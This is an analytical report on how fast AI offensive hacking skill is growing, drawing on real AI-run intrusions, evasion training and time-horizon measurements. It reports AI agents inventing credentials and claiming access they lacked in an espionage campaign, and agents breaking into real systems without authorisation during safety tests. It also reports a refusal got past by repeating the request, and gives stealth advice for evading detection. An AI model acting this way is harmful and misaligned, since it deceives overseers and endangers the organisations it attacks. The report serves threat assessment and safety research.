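A program can easily measure how closely an attack resembles a published profile, but not whether police or intelligence agencies will eventually identify the person behind it. Identification may take years, and the agencies don't always announce what they know. Trainers therefore have almost no results to learn from for this part of operational security.

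### Practising against detection software

Attackers can more easily check whether detection software will notice them by testing against a copy of it. If the software raises an alert, they change something and try again. McKerchar reports that Sophos analysts found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents this way in 2026. The agents produced nearly 80 modules, which tested more than 70 techniques, in days instead of weeks.

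These figures measure how quickly AI agents can run such trials, not how many of the techniques worked. A technique that works against a private copy may still fail at a real company, which may use different settings, a newer version or several products together. Some products also send information back to their makers, so the tests could expose the attacker. Still, testing removes much of the uncertainty about whether a technique will trigger automatic alerts, and an attacker can repeat the tests after each update.

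### Training against an opponent that learns

Training against a copy of a detection product gives an attacker no practice against a defender who responds. To provide that practice, trainers could have an attacker and a defender train against each other so that both improve. Balassone and colleagues propose this as a next step but have not tried it. In one version, called fictitious play, each side repeatedly chooses the best response to what the other has done so far.

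An invented example shows why the opponent has to keep changing. Suppose an attacker can use either stolen passwords or software flaws, and a defender has time to watch either logins or running programs. The attacker's chances of success are:

| | Defender watches logins | Defender watches programs |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 20% | 80% |
| Software flaws | 70% | 30% |

An attacker that practises only against a defender who watches logins will learn to use software flaws every time, and will succeed 70% of the time. If it then meets a defender who watches programs, its success rate falls to 30%. An attacker that picks its method at random, using stolen passwords 40% of the time and software flaws the rest, will succeed half the time against either defender. In a simple game like this one, fictitious play gradually leads both sides to this kind of balance, called a Nash equilibrium,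 where neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Fictitious play can be extremely slow in harder games.

Researchers have already trained AI opponents together on problems that are easier to score. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learned to manipulate other language models. Training it against several defenders at once produced more varied attacks than training it against one. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), attacker and defender models practise on code security. The attacker changes a program, sometimes introducing a weakness, and the defender inspects the change. Trainers can check this form of stealth well because they can run the code to confirm the weakness and then see whether the defender spotted it, whereas a network defender doesn't normally give a verdict on every action.

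On a network, trainers would need most of the following:

- detection software like that used by real organisations, in several versions
- simulated employees whose normal activity an intruder could hide among
- a defender that loses points for disrupting their work
- contests long enough for a defender to watch quietly or read old logs
- a rule for how much an alert should cost the attacker

Such training would be expensive. A training step of 1,000 contests, each as long as those Balassone and colleagues used, would take 6,000 hours of range time. Running them all at once on copies of the company network would require about 20,000 simulated machines. The trainers would have to pay for the defender's model as well as the attacker's.

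Trainers must judge how many points to deduct for an alert, and the model will learn to act on whatever penalty they choose. Suppose that reaching the goal earns 1 point, and a noisy shortcut raises the chance of success from 50% to 70% but always sets off one alert. The shortcut gains 0.2 points on average before the penalty, so it is worth taking if the penalty is 0.1 points but not if it is 0.3. In a real attack, an alert could matter very little to a thief who needs ten minutes but a great deal to a spy who hopes to stay for a year.

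Defenders' rewards involve similar choices. In the simulation in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), the defender can only place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. It gains points when the attacker hits a decoy and loses points when the attacker compromises a real machine. The reward structure was generated with a language model, but how much a successful decoy should count relative to a compromised machine is still a matter of opinion.

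### Whether stealth carries over to a new defence

There is little direct evidence on whether an agent that learns to avoid one defence can avoid another. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that agents trained together in simplified simulations do not transfer to real infrastructure, because the simulations offer a short list of abstract moves instead of real commands. They make this criticism of earlier work without testing it. Language models avoid that particular problem because they can practise with the same commands they would use in an attack.

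The small model that learned to gain administrator rights is a closer comparison. It did well on new machines with familiar weaknesses, but poorly on a kind of weakness it had never practised. Stealth may follow the same pattern. Knowing about a gap in one product is unlikely to help against a product without that gap, and may become useless after an update. General habits, such as scanning less and guessing fewer passwords, should carry over much better. Scanning and password guessing gave the attacker away in most of the contests where a defender noticed it, and McKerchar says that the same signals catch both human and AI intruders. An agent could therefore become much harder to detect by learning a few simple habits, even if it never learned to fool a patient defender.

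## What real intrusions require and how AI has done in them

Records of real break-ins give a rough idea of how often attackers rely on skills that a program can check. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 cases of Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running, but accounted for only about a third of the intrusions. The table's last column adds how an attacker would learn whether each method had worked.

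| Way in | Share of intrusions | How the attacker finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | Runs the exploit, first on a private copy |
| Voice phishing (deceiving someone by phone) | 11% | Makes the call and tries the access it produces |
| Prior compromise (an earlier break-in, often by another group) | 10% | Tries the access |
| Email phishing | 6% | Waits for somebody to respond |

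All four methods end in a fairly clear result, because the attacker either has access or doesn't. They differ mainly in how easily an attacker can practise them. A model can attack a private copy of a program ten thousand times, but nobody can phone the same help desk that often without arousing suspicion. Trainers could use simulated employees, like those in some of Irregular's scenarios, though skill at deceiving them may not carry over to real people.

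Ransomware attackers, who lock up a victim's data and demand payment, often don't break in themselves. 30% of ransomware cases started from a prior compromise, up from 15% a year earlier. A group that gets its access from someone else needs little skill at exploitation, though its supplier may need a lot.

Figures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also show attackers relying on a few familiar methods. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service.

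### How fast intruders move

The median time between a first break-in and a second group taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant doesn't consider the breaches of 2025 to be the direct result of AI, so attackers were already getting much faster without it.

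Defenders are far slower. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and also 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers.

Attackers are also quick to use new flaws. Mandiant estimates that, on average, the first attack came seven days before the patch was released. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could account for much of that average, but it still suggests that many attackers can already get hold of zero-days.

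### What investigated cases leave out

Mandiant counts only intrusions that somebody noticed and asked it to investigate, so its figures are probably biased towards easily caught intruders, as the known AI incidents are. Suppose defenders miss a third of intrusions, and those all last longer than the ones they discover. The true median would then be the 75th percentile of the discovered cases, which could be far longer than 14 days.

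Investigators may also be unable to tell how a long intrusion began, because the logs from the break-in are gone. Kutscher describes a hidden access tool that stayed in place for nearly 400 days, while companies typically keep logs for 90. Figures on how attackers get in are therefore least informative about the attackers who stay hidden longest.

The categories can also hide how much skill an intrusion took. Logging in with a stolen password counts as misuse of a valid account, whether the attacker got the password through a skillful deception or from a public web page.

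More importantly, the shares reflect what attackers chose to do when exploits were expensive. If AI makes exploits much cheaper, attackers may use them where they would previously have phoned a help desk. The 32% figure is therefore not an upper limit on how much AI's skill at exploitation could matter.

### Finding a way through an unfamiliar network

Once inside, an intruder has to make decisions that get very different amounts of feedback:

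| Decision | Feedback from the network | What still takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a password works | Immediate | Whether it is a decoy |
| Which machines matter | Partial, from their names, connections and users | Which ones the organisation depends on |
| Whether a route is a dead end | Slow, from repeated failures | When to give up |
| Which data is valuable | Almost none, since worthless files copy just as easily | What a buyer or a government would want |
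| When to stop | None until it is too late | Whether more data is worth the risk |

A program can therefore check many of an intruder's actions but few of the reasons for choosing them. Practice on a cyber range can still improve some of these choices, but an agent will find it harder to learn which data is valuable this way, because the range's designers normally decide in advance what it has to steal.

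Knowing when to stop is harder still. Suppose each extra day inside a network brings in data worth $10,000 and carries a 2% risk of exposure. Staying is worthwhile only if exposure would cost the intruder less than $500,000. An intruder has to guess the value of the data, the risk of exposure and the cost of exposure, and rarely finds out whether the guesses were right.

Intruders can avoid some of these judgements. A thief can copy everything and look for the valuable files later, where no defender is watching, but copying so much may attract attention.

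### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which attackers used its Claude models against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the attackers. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains that people set the objectives and rough limits, while Claude explored networks, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data. The attackers used familiar open-source tools and put most of their effort into software that connected those tools to Claude.

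AI Magazine (2026) reports that AI independently carried out 80% to 90% of the attack in an espionage campaign. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the campaign succeeded in only a small number of cases.

Claude also invented credentials, claimed access it didn't have, and presented public information as an important discovery. People had to check whether credentials worked and whether findings were worth pursuing. Irregular says this slowed the campaign and was one of the main practical barriers to full autonomy.

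Whether a password works is one of the easiest things in hacking to check, and a simple program could have caught many of the false claims. It is much harder to check whether a finding is worth pursuing. Some of the human work in the campaign was therefore needed because the model was unreliable at an easily checked task. Better models or software could make that work unnecessary fairly soon.

This account warrants caution because nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which could see what the attackers asked its model to do but may have had a poorer view of what happened inside the victims' networks. The announcement lists the targets only by type, such as banks and chemical manufacturers, so outsiders can't easily confirm the details. Anthropic also sells the model, so a story about its abilities could serve as advertising as well as a warning.

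The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. If it is a share of individual actions, the remaining 10–20% could include every important decision. If it is a share of working time, each intrusion would need only a tenth to a fifth of the human hours, so the same team could run five to ten times as many as before. Anthropic attributes the attack partly to models' general ability to follow complex instructions and partly to specific skills, especially coding.

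### Intrusions run by AI agents in 2026

In early 2026, the International AI Safety Report found that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, according to Briefly's *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks*. By August, security companies had described several intrusions in which agents did most or all of the work.

The first intrusion using an AI agent that the security company Sysdig captured took place on May 10. After the attacker broke into an internet-facing tool for running code, the agent chose its actions as it went instead of following a prepared script. The attack went from the break-in to a copy of an internal database in less than an hour. The median time defenders take to notice an intrusion, according to Mandiant, is 14 days, which is more than 300 times as long.

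Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, presented another Sysdig case as ransomware run by an AI agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer*, the agent got in through a known flaw, collected credentials, reached another system and encrypted 1,342 configuration items. It left a ransom note but never saved or sent the decryption key, so paying would not have recovered the data.

The agent completed the easily visible part of the job but botched the part that would make victims pay. It isn't clear that this was a failure of judgement. A program can easily check whether a key decrypts a file, and a criminal who loses money this way has a strong reason to add that check.

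The most ambitious known case was an attack on government systems in Taiwan in early July. The security company Dream says it found the attackers' working files, an archive of roughly 1,400 items. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* summarises what Dream found:

- The attack ran in 12 waves over about four days.
- Up to eight agents worked in parallel, each with its own target or technique.
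- They mapped 21 connected government systems and broke into 85 employee accounts.
- They stole more than 2,500 personnel records.

The agents also did some of the planning that an unfamiliar network requires. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, quoted in TechRadar, says they ranked possible routes, changed direction when a technique failed and looked up alternatives online. But he also says they "invented nothing new", and that every confirmed route relied on familiar weaknesses in logins and software interfaces.

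Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack without blaming a particular country, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. This supports Dream's account, but doesn't establish how little the human operators did. Tenable says the attack reached a nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies, while the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT describes only reconnaissance of them, which is much easier than getting in.

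In other cases, individual attackers worked on a larger scale. ExtraHop describes one who used AI against firewalls and similar equipment in 55 countries. In *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, Morris reports a case from Google's threat researchers in which an attacker used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass password-stealing campaign in under six hours.

ExtraHop also describes a thief who stole an encrypted wallet file from a server holding about 70 bitcoin. Investigators found no sign that the thief had spent the coins or made money from the other stolen data, so stealing the file was apparently easier than profiting from it.

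Security companies have an interest in publicising AI attacks, and they discover the careless ones most easily. These cases show what attackers can do with AI, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all attacks AI now carries out.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

AI companies' own security tests provided some accidental evidence in the summer of 2026, when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

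Researchers later found more activity by OpenAI's agents than the company had first reported. Fortune (2026) describes one case in which the agents searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The keys worked, and an agent can use that kind of feedback immediately. But the site's purpose was to publish crime figures, so a working key was poor evidence that the agents had found anything secret.

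AISI found 19 cases of unauthorised action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two of its challenges, and says that none of these actions succeeded. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the incidents it reviewed happened in evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial use.

### AI agents and human testers

Companies already hire human teams, known as red teams, to break into their live networks and report the weaknesses. The time such a team needs is a natural standard for judging AI agents.

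CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) describes a real attack that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, investigated. The attackers directed AI agents that monitored results, acted and replanned in a loop. CraftedSignal compares the attack's duration, under ten hours, with the about two weeks a human red team would typically need.

If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the attackers needed about an eighth of that working time. Much of the saving in calendar time comes from agents working in parallel and overnight.

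However, the comparison is with an estimate, and no red team attacked the same network. Unlike criminals, red teams also have to avoid disrupting their client's business and document what they find. A fairer trial would give agents and red teams the same live network, rules and deadline, and would count false findings as well as real ones. It would also need to measure how much human help the agents received, since people directed them in the Unit 42 case.

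### The NCSC's assessment to 2028

The NCSC published its projections in November 2026, in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and in its annual review. It says attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. It says China, Russia and other states are also highly likely to be using AI routinely in cyber operations by then. On the scale that UK government analysts use, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%.

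The NCSC expects attackers to use AI mostly to scale up familiar tactics. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports the agency's view that AI is more likely to enhance existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the agency had predicted in June that attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

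AI models found thousands of new flaws in a year, but an attacker doesn't need a new flaw if the victim hasn't fixed an old one. The agents in Taiwan made a lot of progress with familiar weaknesses.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said there was "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). As of September, however, Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing patches.

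On December 1, after two OpenAI models had solved AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could already compromise some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards (quoted in KBY Technologies, *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability*, 2026). It thinks such attacks would probably be detectable, and warns that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

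It also expects similar abilities to reach open models, which anyone can download and run privately, during 2027.

### Whether attackers need better judgement

Some of this evidence suggests that poor judgement still limits AI in serious operations. Agents have exaggerated their findings, and people have had to decide which mattered. A spy who wants to stay in a ministry's network for a year needs to know which documents are worth the risk, and a mistake can end the operation.

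Attackers who will accept almost any victim can make up for a lot of bad judgement by attacking many targets. Suppose an AI agent has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each of 30 organisations. It will get into three on average, and has a 96% chance of getting into at least one. That may satisfy a criminal, but a spy who needs one particular organisation still has only a 10% chance.

Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now deliberately attack backups, identity services and the systems that manage virtual machines, because this makes it much harder for victims to recover without paying. An AI agent has to find those systems, but they serve similar purposes in most companies, so the agent may need less judgement than a spy sorting through unfamiliar documents.

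Making money from a break-in can still be difficult. The victim has to believe that payment will restore the data, and the attacker has to collect the money without getting caught. If these steps remain slow, income won't rise in proportion to the number of break-ins. That could help explain why attacks had not risen as fast as AI's hacking skill by September 2026, although attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

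The volume argument looks strongest for quick theft, extortion and vandalism. Even in espionage, AI doesn't need good judgement if a few experienced people can make the judgement calls for many intrusions at once.

Attacking many targets helps much less when an attacker needs a particular system to fail at a particular time. The UK and EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, and Constantin reports that 500,000 people could have lost power if it had worked. Breaking into hundreds of other companies would not have had the same effect.

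## How fast the skill has grown and how far checking explains it

Known attacks are a poor gauge of how fast AI is getting better at hacking. Researchers get better estimates by testing how long a hacking task an AI can complete. On the tasks tested so far, that length has doubled every few months since late 2024. It is much harder to show that automatic checking caused this growth.

### Measuring skill in human working time

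METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its researchers hire skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They then run an AI agent on each task six times and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is:

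P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

The number k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and k at 1, the agent completes two-hour tasks 50% of the time, one-hour tasks 67% of the time and 30-minute tasks 80% of the time. Its 50% horizon is therefore two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success may also be well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and always failed about a third.

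AISI applies the method to hacking, using short, self-contained tasks such as breaking into a web application. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. Each agent gets 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. To get a doubling time, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

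### The doubling times

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research company, made its own estimate with 291 hacking tasks and ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026. METR's latest figure, for tasks that mostly involve software, comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year:

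| Estimate | Skill and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking, since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
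| METR, November 2026 | Mostly software | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences within a year. In that time, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes with a doubling time of eight months, 94 minutes with 4.7 months and 160 minutes with 3.6 months.

Progress soon exceeded AISI's February estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than either of AISI's trends predicted, and AISI could not tell whether the results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks in the suite that take an expert more than eight hours, and did so every time. The longest takes 12 hours, so the suite could not be used to find the task length at which the model would start to fail.

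The figures in the table are not strictly comparable. Lyptus uses a 50% threshold and allows two million tokens, while AISI uses 80% and 2.5 million. The threshold should affect the doubling time less than the horizon, because the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate if k stays constant. The estimates also cover different periods, tasks and human experts, which is a bigger difference.

METR's software figure also partly measures hacking skill, because its task suite includes cybersecurity. *How to game the METR plot* finds that most of METR's tasks lasting about 1.5 to 3.5 hours are either capture-the-flag exercises or machine-learning engineering. This overlap makes the closeness of METR's figure to AISI's hacking figure less impressive than it looks.

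### How much the estimates can bear

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the best models, but they have the weakest human data. AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of that length (METR, 2026). It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November figures use new, harder tasks, on which the best public models reach 27 hours.

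Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons much more than the doubling times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. For example, METR may have used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

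In a similar test of AISI's hacking trend, leaving out any one model keeps the doubling time before Mythos Preview between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

However, the same proportional increase in human task time may not always be equally hard for an AI to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. An AI can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls within the two-to-30-minute range. If AISI's hacking tasks have a similar range in which longer tasks are barely harder, some of the fast growth AISI measured came from models improving within it. This would not explain the success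 of later models on tasks lasting eight hours or more.

Time horizons can also understate what an attacker could do. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or AI agents could divide the work. Searching a large program for flaws can often be divided in the same way. An AI with a horizon of a few hours could search millions of lines of code in small pieces, and its horizon would not reflect the scale of the search.

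### What it takes to use the skill

RAND compared people using the chatbots of 2025 with the AI agents of 2026 on the same set of capture-the-flag exercises. The people included novices and technically experienced users, some with a background in security. They almost never solved the harder exercises in the eight hours they had, and the chatbots gave no statistically significant benefit. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every exercise in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

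RAND's comparison shows a striking change in what a novice can do, but it can't separate the effect of better models from that of better ways of using them. A chatbot gives advice that a person has to understand and carry out, while an agent runs the commands itself, checks the results and tries again. So even a somewhat better model could have produced a large change once people no longer had to carry out its instructions. The exercises also had no active defenders.

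AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that models anyone can download trail the leading models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lyptus estimates 5.7 months. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly matched February's Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on its cyber ranges.

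The open models are also cheaper. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5. It sometimes refused hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. When AISI ran these tests, no open model had matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI does not assume that open models will catch up as quickly this time.

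The longer delay on ranges would make sense if developers can catch up fastest where models can practice easily and every attempt is checked quickly. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it tested few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether an open model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

### More computing and better agent software

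Extra computing per attempt makes a model's horizon much longer. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. That increase is about 1.8 doublings, equal to about ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent rate of 5.7 months per doubling.

AISI and Irregular found a similar effect on their private tasks. Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to models' success rate on AISI's tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that rises from 5% at two million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from ten million tokens to 50 million. Even then, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

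But more computing per attempt can't explain the doubling times in AISI's trend, because AISI gave every model the same 2.5 million tokens. Newer models solved longer tasks within that limit, and they also gained more than older models when AISI raised it. Real attackers benefit from both improvements, so hacking ability in practice may be growing faster than horizons measured at a fixed token limit.

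The fact that agents do better with longer attempts is indirect evidence that automatic checking helps explain the growth in hacking skill, because extra computing is most useful to an agent that can tell whether it has succeeded. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the same gains may not hold for all software engineering tasks. Hacking exercises may give agents clearer signs of success than some of those tasks, but AISI did not test this explanation.

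Better agent software is harder to rule out. This software lets a model run commands, keeps notes when the model's memory fills up and decides when to stop. AISI says it can't measure precisely how much of the gain from long attempts comes from the software and how much from the model. But it used the same type of software for old and new models, and the newer models still made better use of long attempts. AISI also deliberately keeps its software simple when it measures time horizons. Agent software therefore probably explains more of the change RAND saw than of AISI's doubling times.

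### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general training is the best-known challenge to the idea that practice on checked hacking tasks drives the growth in skill. Reports of the statement differ. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* says only that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for hacking, while *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* rules out any training on security tasks. The first version leaves open the possibility that the model practised fixing security bugs as part of ordinary programming.

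Other developers do train on hacking, including Xiaomi for its MiMo models and OpenAI for GPT-5.3 Codex. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer who knows the kinds of tasks in a test can easily raise its model's score by training on similar ones, and says that OpenAI has openly targeted capture-the-flag skills.

In Lyptus's tests, GPT-5.3 Codex, which had training aimed at hacking, had about the same horizon as Opus 4.6. This is only weak evidence that such training isn't the main cause of the gains, since Opus 4.6 may have had similar training. Mythos Preview is stronger evidence, because it was better at exploitation than almost any other model of its time, apparently without a training programme for it.

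Model size is another possible explanation for the gains. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview is not a break in the trend after accounting for the passage of time and Anthropic's renewed ability to build larger models. A larger model can learn more from the same text without any check on its answers.

AI has also been improving faster in general. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR could not publish it. If the estimate is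 right, hacking skill would probably have grown faster too, even if no model had been trained on automatically checked hacking tasks.

Checks are still part of the explanation, because coding practice is also checked. Much of what a model learns from that practice is useful for exploitation, including how to follow values through unfamiliar code, find out why a program failed, and try a fix and look at the result. General improvement in coding and training against checks are therefore not really competing explanations, and the Mythos case fits both.

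The gains could also come from changes that don't need automatic checking, such as larger models and more training text. It is unclear from Anthropic's statement how much of Mythos Preview's skill came from each.

### Testing the explanation against the record

Growth sped up when developers began training heavily against automatic checks, as we would expect if checks drive progress. AISI counts its 4.7-month doubling time from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared, and Lyptus finds faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

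That speed-up is useful but smaller than some people had expected. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but progress was only about 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. *METR Time Horizons* also credited reinforcement learning with the faster pace, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that training took up a sizable share of computing. METR's figure for November 2026 shows no slowdown yet, so either reinforcement learning still has room to grow or something else is now helping.

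If good checks explain the growth, hacking should also improve about as fast as programming, since both have them. AISI's doubling times of 4.7 months for hacking and 4.2 for software, both at an 80% threshold, fit this prediction. But general AI progress would produce similar figures, and METR's suite includes hacking tasks, so the two skills aren't cleanly separated.

Comparing skills within hacking is more informative, because the checks differ while the model stays the same. GPT-6 Astra made large gains over its predecessor at exploitation but barely improved on Irregular's evasion tasks, which is the clearest evidence that automatic checking explains the speed of progress. The results for long attacks are evidence against that explanation. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview, it found "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag exercises but "significant improvement" on multi-step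 attacks, where useful feedback is rarer and practice takes more resources.

The contrast may partly reflect how little room was left on the easier tests. Mythos Preview solved every exercise in Cybench on its first attempt, so no later model can do better there. But scores on long attacks have also risen. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of coordinating a whole attack, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%, Opus 4.8 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. These gains are evidence against the idea that AI improves only at short tasks with immediate feedback, but not against broader versions of that idea, because the attacks still end in a checkable result.

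The best evidence on skills with no good check comes from outside hacking. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes tasks in METR's November update that need judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a grade METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

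So models are weaker at judgement than at coding, as the explanation predicts, but they are improving at both. Nobody can yet say how much more slowly they are improving at judgement, because two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

The gap is wider for real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own research tasks with estimates extrapolated from METR's tests. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolated between June and October 2026.

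Poor checks don't fully explain that gap, because work inside a company also depends on background knowledge and other people, which METR's tasks deliberately leave out. METR got a cleaner result by keeping the task the same and changing only the scoring. AI performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. This is a smaller problem for an attacker, whose code doesn't need anyone's approval.

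### Finding flaws on a fixed budget

The research group Epoch AI compared public evidence on two hacking skills, developing exploits and finding vulnerabilities, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Its researchers combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

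Some sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI found that the disagreement arose because some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the older benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

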